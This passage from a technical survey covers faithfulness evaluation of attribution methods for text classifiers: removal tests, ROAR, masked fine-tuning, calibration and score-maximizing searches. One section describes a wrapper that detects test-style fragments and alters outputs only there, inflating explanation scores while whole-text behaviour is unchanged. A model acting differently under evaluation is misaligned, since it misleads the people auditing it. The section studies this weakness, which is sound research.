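After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, across five datasets. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. On the model where Grad-ELLM's lead was larger, it would be fourth without the BoolQ dataset. BoolQ scores reach 2.4 because partly zeroed texts changed the output more than an all-zero text did. Huang and Chan note that the attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, and they can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the wrong tokens first.

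*When Explainability Meets Privacy* still uses uncorrected soft scores, giving them half the weight in its overall measure of explanation quality. Differences between attribution methods in that study may therefore partly reflect how high each method's attribution scores tend to be.

### Removal that favors one answer

Missing words can also bias a model toward a particular answer regardless of the text's content, as happened in the noun-removal tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. The results below cover MNLI, the first round of ANLI, and RTE, a yes-or-no task in which the model decides whether one text entails another.

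To separate this bias from lost information, they recentre the answer scores. For each kind of removal, they average the model's score for each answer over all items, subtract that average from every item's score and then choose the highest. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four items after removal, so it answers "yes" every time. The average is 0.75, so after recentring the first two answers are "yes" and the last two are "no". If those are the correct answers, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, which shows that the model's scores still distinguished the items. The procedure doesn't use the correct answers, but it needs the scores and a reasonably balanced set of items. If nearly every correct answer were "yes", recentring could introduce errors.

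| Model and dataset | Most common answer, intact text | Most common answer, no nouns | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost after recentring (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B, MNLI | 63% | 96% | 31.9 | 25.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, ANLI | 56% | 97% | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTE | 64% | 99% | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 51% | 90% | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o, MNLI | 38% | 65% | 28.2 | 20.9 |
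| OLMo 3 7B, RTE | 62% | 60% | 21.7 | 23.5 |

For Qwen3.8 on RTE, about ten of the 36 lost points came from the preference for one answer, and the other 25 were lost because the model no longer had the information or could no longer use it. Muse Glimmer gave one answer to 97% of ANLI items, yet recentring recovered fewer than two points, so an extreme preference doesn't mean that the information is still there. OLMo 3 7B didn't develop a preference for one answer and gained nothing from recentring.

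Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same drift on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. As they removed more of the evidence, most models answered "yes" more often. Accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% on questions whose correct answer was "yes", and almost all the drop in accuracy came from the other questions. In a removal test on such a model, "yes" would be the default label, so removing words would rarely change a "yes" prediction.

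## Retraining or recalibrating the model for missing tokens

A better replacement operator makes an altered text more like the classifier's training data, but the classifier still has not been trained to handle missing words. To address this, researchers train a model on inputs with parts missing, or correct its outputs afterwards, so that a drop in accuracy or confidence more plausibly reflects lost information. However, the results may then describe a different model from the one whose predictions people wanted to explain.

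### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues called their procedure ROAR, for remove and retrain. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
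4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and run the same procedure with random rankings.

If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than with random rankings. Training runs vary, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each ranking and removal level. The table shows the accuracy of the new networks with 90% of the pixels removed, so a lower number means a better ranking.

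| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random rankings on all three datasets. Without retraining, both had seemed to work because accuracy fell steeply no matter what was removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. They take the average square and the variance, respectively, of gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image.

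The poor result is partly due to how the scores were ranked. A pixel with a large negative gradient goes to the bottom of the list, even though the output is very sensitive to it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, the basic methods slightly outperformed random rankings.

A method may score well on ROAR partly because it removes pixels in solid blocks. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested how much the shape of the removed area matters. New networks reached 62% accuracy on bird photographs missing a random 90% of their pixels, but only 5% on photographs missing a random rectangle of the same size, though neither choice uses any information about the model. Blurring an attribution map can't add such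 information either, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues tested only images, and the effect may differ in text.

### What new networks can hide

Retraining can hide a word's importance when other words in the text carry the same information. Suppose a classifier labels "The movie is great. I really liked it." positive because of "great", and an attribution method correctly ranks that word first. If the experimenter masks "great" and trains a new classifier, the new one can learn to rely on "liked". Accuracy then stays high, and the correct ranking looks no better than a random one.

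Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a retrained model rather than the original. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may have been either useless or redundant. So ROAR can support a ranking, but a poor score doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

Their demonstration on artificial data shows how much the original and retrained models can differ in accuracy. The data have 16 features, which all share the same source of noise, but only four carry a signal about the label. They removed the 12 features without a signal first, which they treat as the worst possible order. The original linear model lost accuracy quickly, but retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining overrated a bad ranking.

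But the original model did use those 12 features, as a smaller example shows. Suppose there are three features, 2z + η, z + η and η, where z is the signal and η is the noise. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model essentially subtracts the third feature from the first, which leaves 2z. The third feature carries no information about the label by itself, but setting it to zero changes the output to 2z + η and causes errors. A retrained model can subtract the second feature from the first instead and do almost as well. ROAR would then count the third feature as unimportant, which is a fair description of the data, even though the original model relies on that feature.

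*GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to compare explanations of image classifiers, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explanation method identifies the key features of a dataset, whereas AOPC measures one particular model.

### Recursive ROAR for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and changed it to deal with redundancy. They mask the top 10% of tokens, train a new model, and use that model to rank the tokens again before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is masked in the film review, "liked" should move to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round. They replace words with a mask token because deleting them would change the length of the text, which may hint at the label.

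Their summary score compares two areas:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked).

A score of 0% means the method did no better than random, and 100% means accuracy fell to its floor at the first step. The experiments used an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa, each trained with five seeds. The datasets were two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB), two sets of medical records, SNLI, and three artificial question-answering tasks (bAbI). The table gives the RACU scores for five of the eight datasets.

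| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Diabetes records | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

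No method was best in every case. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM but had the highest score for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a good score on one classifier doesn't show that the method can be trusted on another. Some estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for the −27.9% estimate runs from about −77% to −10%.

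Ranking the tokens again mattered most for the diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. On those records, the gradient method did no better than random with ordinary ROAR, but clearly better than random with the recursive version.

Masking can also leak the correct label. The attribution scores in this study explain the correct label, so "bad" may rank high in negative reviews but low in positive ones. Masking then removes "bad" mainly from the negative reviews, and a new model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at 60% masking, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to this leak. They argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

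Recursive ROAR moves even further from the original model than ROAR does, because only the first 10% of the masked tokens are chosen using the original model's ranking and every later choice uses a new model. Madsen and colleagues therefore present the score as a property of an architecture on a task, with confidence intervals that show what to expect from a single trained model.

### Counterfactual training

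Hase and colleagues train a single model that can handle missing words, so they don't have to train a new one for each removal level. They double every training batch by adding a copy of each text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens and has the same label as the original. They call this counterfactual training.

The model learns how much evidence a fragment contains, even though some copies keep their label after losing the words that supported it. If a fragment comes from positive reviews 70% of the time, the standard training loss is lowest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. Feng and colleagues' entropy fine-tuning instead pushes the probabilities toward equality even when a fragment is informative.

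In the sentiment dictionary example, the two copies of BERT gave "superb" different importance scores because neither had learned what to predict for a lone mask token. If half the dictionary's words are positive, counterfactual training should move both copies' predicted probability of a positive label for that token toward 0.5. The importance of "superb" would then be about 0.45 in both.

Counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy by up to 22.9 points on SNLI inputs with tokens removed. It lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

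It also changed the explanation scores. The table shows these scores, in percentage points, for random search, which tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
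| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier scores were inflated. A standard model can give confidences near 0 or 1 on unfamiliar inputs, and a search for high scores will find the sets of tokens that produce these extremes. After the model has been trained on many incomplete texts, removing tokens should lower its confidence mainly when they carried evidence. A lower score can therefore come from a sounder test, so higher explanation scores are not a good reason to prefer the standard model.

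The SNLI results fit this account well. The standard model was slightly more confident on the selected fragments than on the full texts. After counterfactual training, the model was about 15 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full texts, as one would expect if the earlier confidence was unjustified.

The large drop on BoolQ has another possible cause. A model trained to answer from a small part of a passage may learn to use several pieces of evidence where it used to depend on one. Removing any one piece then affects the prediction less, so comprehensiveness falls while sufficiency stays good or improves, as happened on BoolQ. This redundancy lowers the best comprehensiveness score any ranking can reach, so some of the 24 points may come from a change in how the model works rather than an improvement in the test.

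### Models built to have their explanations tested

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) developed this approach further, aiming to train a classifier that accepts any pattern of missing tokens as soon as it is deployed. In masked fine-tuning, half of each training batch stays intact. For each text in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The data used to decide when to stop training also include a masked copy, so that the chosen model handles both intact and masked texts.

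They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two of the bAbI tasks, the larger model failed to converge in up to three of five runs. Masking every training text, instead of leaving half of them intact, did lower accuracy.

A simple first check is to mask every token in the text. Only the text's length is left, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common label. Models given ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those given masked fine-tuning reached it.

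Partly masked texts need a different check because nobody knows how accurate a model should be on them. Madsen and colleagues use MaSF, a statistical test from image recognition:

1. They run randomly masked validation texts through the model and record the usual range of the values inside it.
2. They mask the test texts in the order given by an attribution method and compare the resulting values with that range.
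3. They combine the comparisons into one p-value for the whole test set. A value below 0.05 indicates that at least some of the masked texts look unfamiliar to the model.

The second step matters because an attribution method may mask all the opinion words in a review and leave the rest, a pattern that the random masks used in training rarely produce. The masked texts passed the test consistently only after masked fine-tuning, and even then a few datasets failed at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, because the test can't establish that there is no difference.

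The experimenter can then run the recursive test on one model, ranking the remaining tokens again after each round of masking. The model is not retrained between rounds, so it cannot learn to guess the label from the pattern of masks. On SST-2, the gradient method had a RACU of 40.4%, compared with 26.1% in the recursive ROAR study, and integrated gradients had 45.3%, compared with 32.9%. These comparisons are imperfect because the classifiers differ.

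Leave-one-out scored much higher, at 171.3%. A score can exceed 100% when the method separates words that support the label from words that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite answer, which lowers accuracy below its level on fully masked text. Madsen and colleagues expected methods based on masking to do well on a model that supports masking. But the test also removes words by masking them, which gives these methods an advantage on any model.

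### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Retraining is impossible for someone who can't change the model's weights. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026), Sridhar, Xue and Wong correct the model's scores without changing the model. They correct for missingness bias, the same drift toward certain labels that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected by recentring the answer scores.

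The method, MCal, takes the model's raw scores z, one for each label, and computes

corrected scores = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. With four possible answers, this gives only 20 numbers to learn. The training data are pairs of intact and masked inputs. The program adjusts W and b until the corrected scores for the masked input predict, as well as possible, the label that the model gave the intact one. The training problem is convex, so standard methods converge to the best correction of this form. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words, because the bias grows or shrinks with that share.

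Suppose a two-label classifier labels a text positive when its score is above zero. It gives one intact text a score of 2 and another a score of −2. With half the words masked, the scores are −0.5 and −3.5, so both texts are labeled negative. Adding 2 to each masked score gives 1.5 and −1.5, which restores the original labels. If both masked texts had scored −2, no correction based only on the score could separate them.

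Such a constant shift can move the flip point, but when two rankings are used to remove the same number of words from a text, it can't change which one lowers the confidence more. W can change that comparison only if it alters the scores.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of labels predicted for masked and intact inputs. It is zero if the model predicts each label as often on masked inputs as on intact ones. If a model splits its predictions 50/50 between two labels on intact texts and 90/10 on masked ones, the divergence is 0.37.

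For text, Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced up to 90% of the words with a placeholder. Fine-tuning Llama on masked questions left a divergence of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, so even this much more computationally demanding remedy didn't remove the bias. On MedQA, separate corrections for each masking rate reduced the bias more than a single correction did, and accuracy with MCal was comparable or better at every rate. Across their image, text and table datasets, MCal often left less bias than retraining did.

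It is less certain that MCal improves explanations of text. Sridhar and colleagues report improved sufficiency scores for brain scans. For text, they show a MedQA question on which correcting GPT-4o mini raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a symptom relevant to the answer. This makes the explanation more plausible to a doctor but doesn't show that it is more faithful, and they say that further testing is needed.

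### Testing the model that people use

The main objection to these remedies is that an explanation concerns one particular model. If a bank's classifier rejects an application because of one word, showing that a new classifier could work without that word doesn't explain the rejection. The objection applies to ROAR because every point on its curve comes from a different network. Hase and colleagues raise a similar concern about EVAL-X, which trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations.

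Training for missing words before deployment does answer this objection. If the bank uses masked fine-tuning from the start, the experimenter tests the same classifier that rejects the application. That classifier may use different words from one trained in the ordinary way, but this doesn't matter because nobody is using the other model. One study found no measurable loss of accuracy and the other found an average loss of 0.7 points, which seems acceptable for a classifier whose decisions need explaining.

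Fine-tuning on masked texts doesn't solve the problem for a classifier that is already in use, because it produces a new model. Equal accuracy wouldn't show that the two models rely on the same words. Carter and colleagues' two beer-review models, for example, were about equally accurate but typically needed different words. The same caution applies to *F-Fidelity* (2024), which also uses fine-tuning to make altered inputs more familiar, if the fine-tuned model isn't the one in use.

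MCal is an intermediate case because it leaves the network's weights unchanged but adds a correction that changes its responses to incomplete inputs, which are what a removal test measures. The result therefore describes the network together with the correction, and it applies fully to the deployed system only if that system includes the correction.

The options for an existing model also depend on how much access the auditor has to it. Masked fine-tuning requires the weights, and so far Madsen and colleagues have shown it only for models pretrained to fill in masked words, not for those that generate text from left to right. MCal requires the score for each label, which some commercial services don't provide. An auditor who sees only the labels has to test the model as it is and compare several ways of removing words.

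## How a score can rise without a better explanation

Making the altered texts more familiar to the classifier improves a removal test, but a ranking can still score well for reasons unrelated to how well it explains the classifier. The attribution method may compute the same quantity as the test, or the ranking may come from a search for the highest score. The score can also rise while the ranking stays the same if the classifier treats fragments differently from whole texts.

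### A method that computes its own score

No explanation method can score higher than leave-one-out on two published measures because, as Zhou and Shah point out, leave-one-out makes the same calculation as the test in both cases.

The first is the top-token flip with two labels. Leave-one-out finds the deletion that lowers confidence most, so if any single deletion flips the label, that one does.

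To compute the deletion rank correlation, the experimenter deletes each token separately, records how far the classifier's confidence falls, and compares the order of these falls with the order of the attribution scores. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Leave-one-out uses these same falls as its attribution scores, so its correlation is 1. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, LIME came second with 0.527, and random scores got 0.004.

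With three labels, the deletion that lowers confidence most may not be the one that changes the predicted label. Leave-one-out can therefore miss a top-token flip, and input reduction can stop too early for the same reason.

A perfect correlation can also be nearly meaningless. For "a great and superb film", deleting any one word leaves the either-word classifier's confidence unchanged. Suppose a real network behaves almost the same way, but its confidence falls by 0.002 without "film" and by 0.001 without "and". Leave-one-out then ranks "film" first and has a correlation of 1, although the two adjectives decide the label.

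### Operators that favor a method

A milder form of the problem arises when a method and the test used to evaluate it replace words in the same way. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined input marginalization, a version of leave-one-out in which BERT suggests replacements for the missing word. Its inventors had reported that it beat ordinary leave-one-out on a test in which BERT also replaced the removed words. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a test that deletes words. The table shows the area under the removal curve for the first 20% of tokens, where lower is better. e-SNLI is the SNLI dataset with added human explanations.

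| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Leave-one-out and input marginalization each score higher on the test that removes words the same way they do. Pham and colleagues then compared the two methods on retraining tests, human highlights and a check that randomizes the classifier's weights, and found no evidence that input marginalization was better. Leave-one-out had a statistically significant lead in one retraining test, but that test also deleted words, as leave-one-out does, so the similarity may have raised its score there too.

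The weight check exposed a serious fault in input marginalization: its scores hardly depend on the classifier when BERT can easily predict the missing word. For example, when "stepping" is removed from a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives that word a probability of 0.98. The replacement is therefore nearly always the original word, so input marginalization scores "stepping" near zero. The score stayed near zero when the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer.

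*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three attribution methods on SST-2. They were leave-one-out, input marginalization and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding. Changing the test could make any of the three come first.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked words deleted | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
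| Top-ranked words replaced by BERT | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Low-ranked words padded | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Besides using a different operator, the last test removes the low-ranked words, so it measures sufficiency, while the other two measure necessity. HEDGE may simply be better at finding sufficient words.

Ju and colleagues call the underlying problem a logic trap because a removal test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes only one token, for example, is the leave-one-out method. A good result therefore shows that two attribution methods agree, but not that either is faithful. They also warn against calling a method unreliable because it explains similar texts differently, and against treating human annotations as the correct explanation. A BERT model they trained on reading-comprehension questions kept its answer in 64.0% of cases when they blanked out the question,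 whereas a person would need the question to answer.

Their conclusion that researchers shouldn't use removal tests to compare attribution methods at all seems too strong. The fall in confidence after removing a set of words shows how the classifier responds to losing them, whichever method chose them. And if a method still leads when the test uses a different removal operator from its own, the lead can't come from sharing an operator with the test. But the operator is only one of the researcher's choices. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three settings that every faithfulness score requires, so someone who tries many combinations and publishes one can favor a method without changing it.

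### Building a ranking to maximize the score

If a high score means a good explanation, one could skip the attribution method and search for the ranking with the highest score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had suggested such a search as a best-case baseline for images, and noted that its result could count as a valid explanation. Zhou and Shah carried out the search for text. They maximized comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency score, which simplifies because the confidence on the full text cancels:

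difference = 1/(N + 1) · Σ [f(top k tokens alone) − f(all other tokens)], for k = 0 to N.

At every step, the score compares the classifier's confidence on the top-ranked tokens with its confidence on the rest of the text. A random ranking scores zero on average for any classifier, because both groups of tokens are random fragments and, over all the steps, they cover the same range of sizes.

The ranking comes from a beam search much like the one that finds the limits for normalized AOPC. The search tries every token in first place, then extends the best partial rankings one token at a time, adding the next term of the sum at each step.

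The earlier text "not bad great", with its invented probabilities, shows how this works. The terms for k = 0 and k = 3 cancel, so only two choices matter, and the table gives the first.

| Word in first place | Confidence on it alone | Confidence on the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| bad | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

With a beam of one, the search keeps "great" first. Putting "bad" second adds 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, while putting "not" second adds only 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The resulting order, "great, bad, not", scores 0.70/4 = 0.175. Leave-one-out would rank the words "bad, great, not", which scores 0.025.

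On SST-2, the search scored 0.720 with a beam of 100. LIME, the best of the existing methods, scored 0.649, and a random ranking scored 0.006. The search also had the best comprehensiveness (0.740) and the best sufficiency (0.020) separately. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. With a beam of one, it scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds. Since random rankings average zero, LIME reached 90% of the best score found.

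Zhou and Shah then asked whether the search had merely exploited the formula. Its results on scores it had not optimized were mixed but mostly good. It needed the fewest deletions to flip a label (25.2% of tokens, against 28.1% for LIME), but it came third on the top-token flip and had a lower deletion rank correlation than LIME (0.438 against 0.527).

Random rankings get the best score on the insertion rank correlation, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as the experimenter puts words back, lowest-ranked first. A good ranking puts words that oppose the label at the bottom, so confidence should fall before it rises. A random ranking mixes supporting and opposing words, so confidence rises more steadily and the score is better. Zhou and Shah reject the measure for this reason.

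The search might also have relied on quirks of the classifier, such as a word that matters greatly in one fragment and hardly at all in others. To test for such overfitting, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each token's rank and scored the disturbed rankings. If the search had relied on these quirks, small changes in the ranking should have made its score much worse. Its comprehensiveness and flip fraction worsened slightly faster than those of the other methods, but it still outperformed them even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places, in sentences averaging 19 words. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfitted slightly at most. Their test can detect reliance on a few particular fragments, but not a general oddity in how the classifier treats fragments, because the disturbed rankings produce fragments too.

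### When random search beats LIME

Hase and colleagues found that even random search can score very well. Their search tried random sets of tokens and kept the best one, using as many passes through the model as the other methods, typically 1,000. They compared it with LIME on five datasets, using a standard model and a counterfactually trained one for each. Random search had better sufficiency scores in nine of the ten cases, by up to 21.5 points, while LIME had better comprehensiveness scores in seven.

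The comparison slightly favors the search over LIME. Hase and colleagues measure sufficiency with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens kept, and the search can choose a new set at each level. LIME ranks the tokens once, so its top 5% must be part of its top 10%. The search can therefore score higher without giving users one overall ranking to look at.

A search can find and exploit a classifier's unjustified confidence on unfamiliar fragments, which probably explains another part of the lead. With counterfactual training, the lead shrank or disappeared on four of the five datasets. It fell from 21.5 points to 11.7 on SNLI, and LIME moved ahead on a dataset of medical trial reports.

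Hase and colleagues also introduced a search that starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes to each, accepting only those that improve the score. On the standard BoolQ model, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. They recommend it for counterfactually trained models, though these scores are from a standard one.

### Networks trained to score well

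Searching again for every text is slow, so some researchers train a second network to produce high-scoring explanations directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this for image classifiers in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. For each training image, they draw a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, and adjust the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. The average of this probability over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation in training.

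Møller and colleagues say they know of no earlier method that optimizes these curves directly, although Zhou and Shah's search had done so for text. The score for Møller and colleagues' method, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, against 0.422 for RISE. On one classifier, VGG16, their method came fifth. They suggest that this is because their trained network predicts a ranking without testing it on the image, and sometimes picks the wrong part of the image.

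They also checked whether the lead depended on the replacement operator. On one classifier, it held with noise, zeros and blurring, but they had used the same three operators in training. Their checks that don't remove pixels are more independent. The explanations changed least when they added slight noise to the images, and changed substantially when they randomized the classifier's weights, as they should.

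In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) set out to explain models including text classifiers. They collected explanations from existing methods, discarded any that scored poorly on ten faithfulness measures, and trained a network on the rest. A second training objective rewarded the network when its scores for a group of tokens added up to a total that tracked the effect of removing that group. They then evaluated the network on the same ten measures.

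Its average rank was the best or joint best on all four text tasks, though on news articles it only tied with leave-one-out. The comparison with LIME is also weak because LIME was run with only ten altered copies of each text. In Nguyen's experiments, LIME was still improving between 500 and 5,000 copies.

Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten measures, but they assume that an explanation exists whose sums track the removal effects as well as possible for every choice of token groups. Some models have no such explanation. In the three-word example by Hama and colleagues, the best order for inserting words differs from the best order for removing them, so no explanation of that model can be optimal on both.

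### Using the search or doubting the score

These results support two opposite conclusions. Zhou and Shah recommend using the search as the explainer, because researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality have little reason to prefer a method that scores lower and takes longer. The other conclusion follows from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize it. The search may then find whatever raises the score, including things unrelated to how the classifier reached its prediction.

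Which conclusion is right depends on what the explanation is meant to show. If it is meant to show which words lower the classifier's confidence more when deleted than other sets of the same size, searching for such words is the natural method, and a better search gives a better answer. But if it is meant to show which words the classifier used as evidence when it processed the whole text, the score is only a proxy, and it can't prove that a ranking chosen for its high score is correct.

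Zhou and Shah note that any attribution method can be turned into a score by measuring how close other explanations come to its output. The method would be unbeatable on that score, but nobody would accept this as proof of its quality. Zhou and Shah therefore propose judging explanations by practical benefits, such as whether people find more errors with an explanation than without it.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example from consumer credit. US lenders that refuse a loan must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, which measure how the applicant differs from an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues derived a faithfulness score that ranks all notices of a given length exactly as this procedure does. The notice the procedure selects therefore always scores highest, so its score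 is not evidence in its favor. The comparison with a single reference profile still needs to be justified. The official guidance gives two examples of acceptable comparisons, one with applicants who barely passed and one with all applicants, and these might point to other reasons for the same refusal.

### Changing the model's behavior on fragments

The score can also rise even if the ranking and the predictions people see stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a wrapper around a trained classifier. The wrapper leaves the classifier's output unchanged on ordinary texts, but when it detects a fragment like those the test creates, it replaces the output with one that raises the score.

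The table shows comprehensiveness on Movies, ERASER's set of film reviews, when the experimenter removes the top 10% of tokens.

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier performed equally well on whole reviews with and without the wrapper, and the highlighted words were the same. Yet random highlights scored 0.65 on the wrapped classifier, while LIME scored 0.38 on the original. The paper prints the same scores for random highlights on BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the pattern also appears on three other datasets, where random highlights scored 0.65 to 0.91 with the wrapper and no method scored above 0.31 without it.

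The wrapper can change the classifier's confidence on fragments without being noticed, because training and accuracy checks constrain only its confidence on whole texts, which is all that ordinary users see. On Movies, the original classifier averaged 77.7% confidence on the words left after removal, so the wrapper had plenty of room to lower it. Sufficiency improved far less, by 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on the highlighted words alone.

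Ordinary training can unintentionally produce the same kind of difference as such a wrapper, but smaller. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different faithfulness scores because they respond differently to masked texts. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning, which makes a model less confident on fragments, would probably raise comprehensiveness for many rankings at once. A team that trained its classifier this way could mistake the higher score for a better explanation.

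A score can still be inflated when a separate model does the testing. EVAL-X trains its own evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether this evaluator can predict the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. With 100 highlighted words, the evaluator was 92.4% accurate, almost the same as the classifier on whole reviews (92.5%). The highlights depended on the classifier only through its predicted label, so they couldn't show which words it had used.

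### What a user can check

A user comparing published scores should check how the attribution method and the test each remove words. LIME usually deletes them, as did Zhou and Shah's test, and this match may account for part of LIME's lead over gradient methods, which delete nothing. Rerunning the test with a mask token in place of each removed word would show how much of the lead remains.

The user should also ask whether anyone used the score to build the explanation, whether by searching openly for a high-scoring explanation, filtering training examples by the score, or choosing the method's settings by it. A score obtained this way is still useful as an estimate of the best possible result when judging other methods. To support the explanation itself, researchers need a test that played no part in producing it, such as one with a known answer. Madsen and colleagues also require the classifier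 to be trained on masked texts before they use Zhou and Shah's search, because the original study had left the problem of unfamiliar inputs unsolved.

Finally, the user can check whether the classifier treats whole texts and fragments differently by deleting a random tenth of the words from many texts. In Hsia and colleagues' film-review experiment, this lowered the original classifier's confidence by 0.01 on average and the wrapped classifier's by 0.65. Averaging Zhou and Shah's difference over every step also keeps random rankings from gaining, because they must then average zero on any classifier.

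Neither check is enough if a wrapper reacts only to the words that one attribution method selects. The user can then put one or two of the removed words back and see how the confidence changes. A jump in a single text may be normal, because some classifiers need two words together, but the same jump in nearly every text would be a reason to distrust the score.

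## Checking the test with random rankings and planted words

Removal scores have no fixed scale, so before trusting one, the experimenter should run the same test on rankings known to be bad or good. Random rankings serve as the bad ones. For good ones, the experimenter can plant a word that decides the label and check whether the attribution method and the removal score identify it.

### Random and reversed rankings

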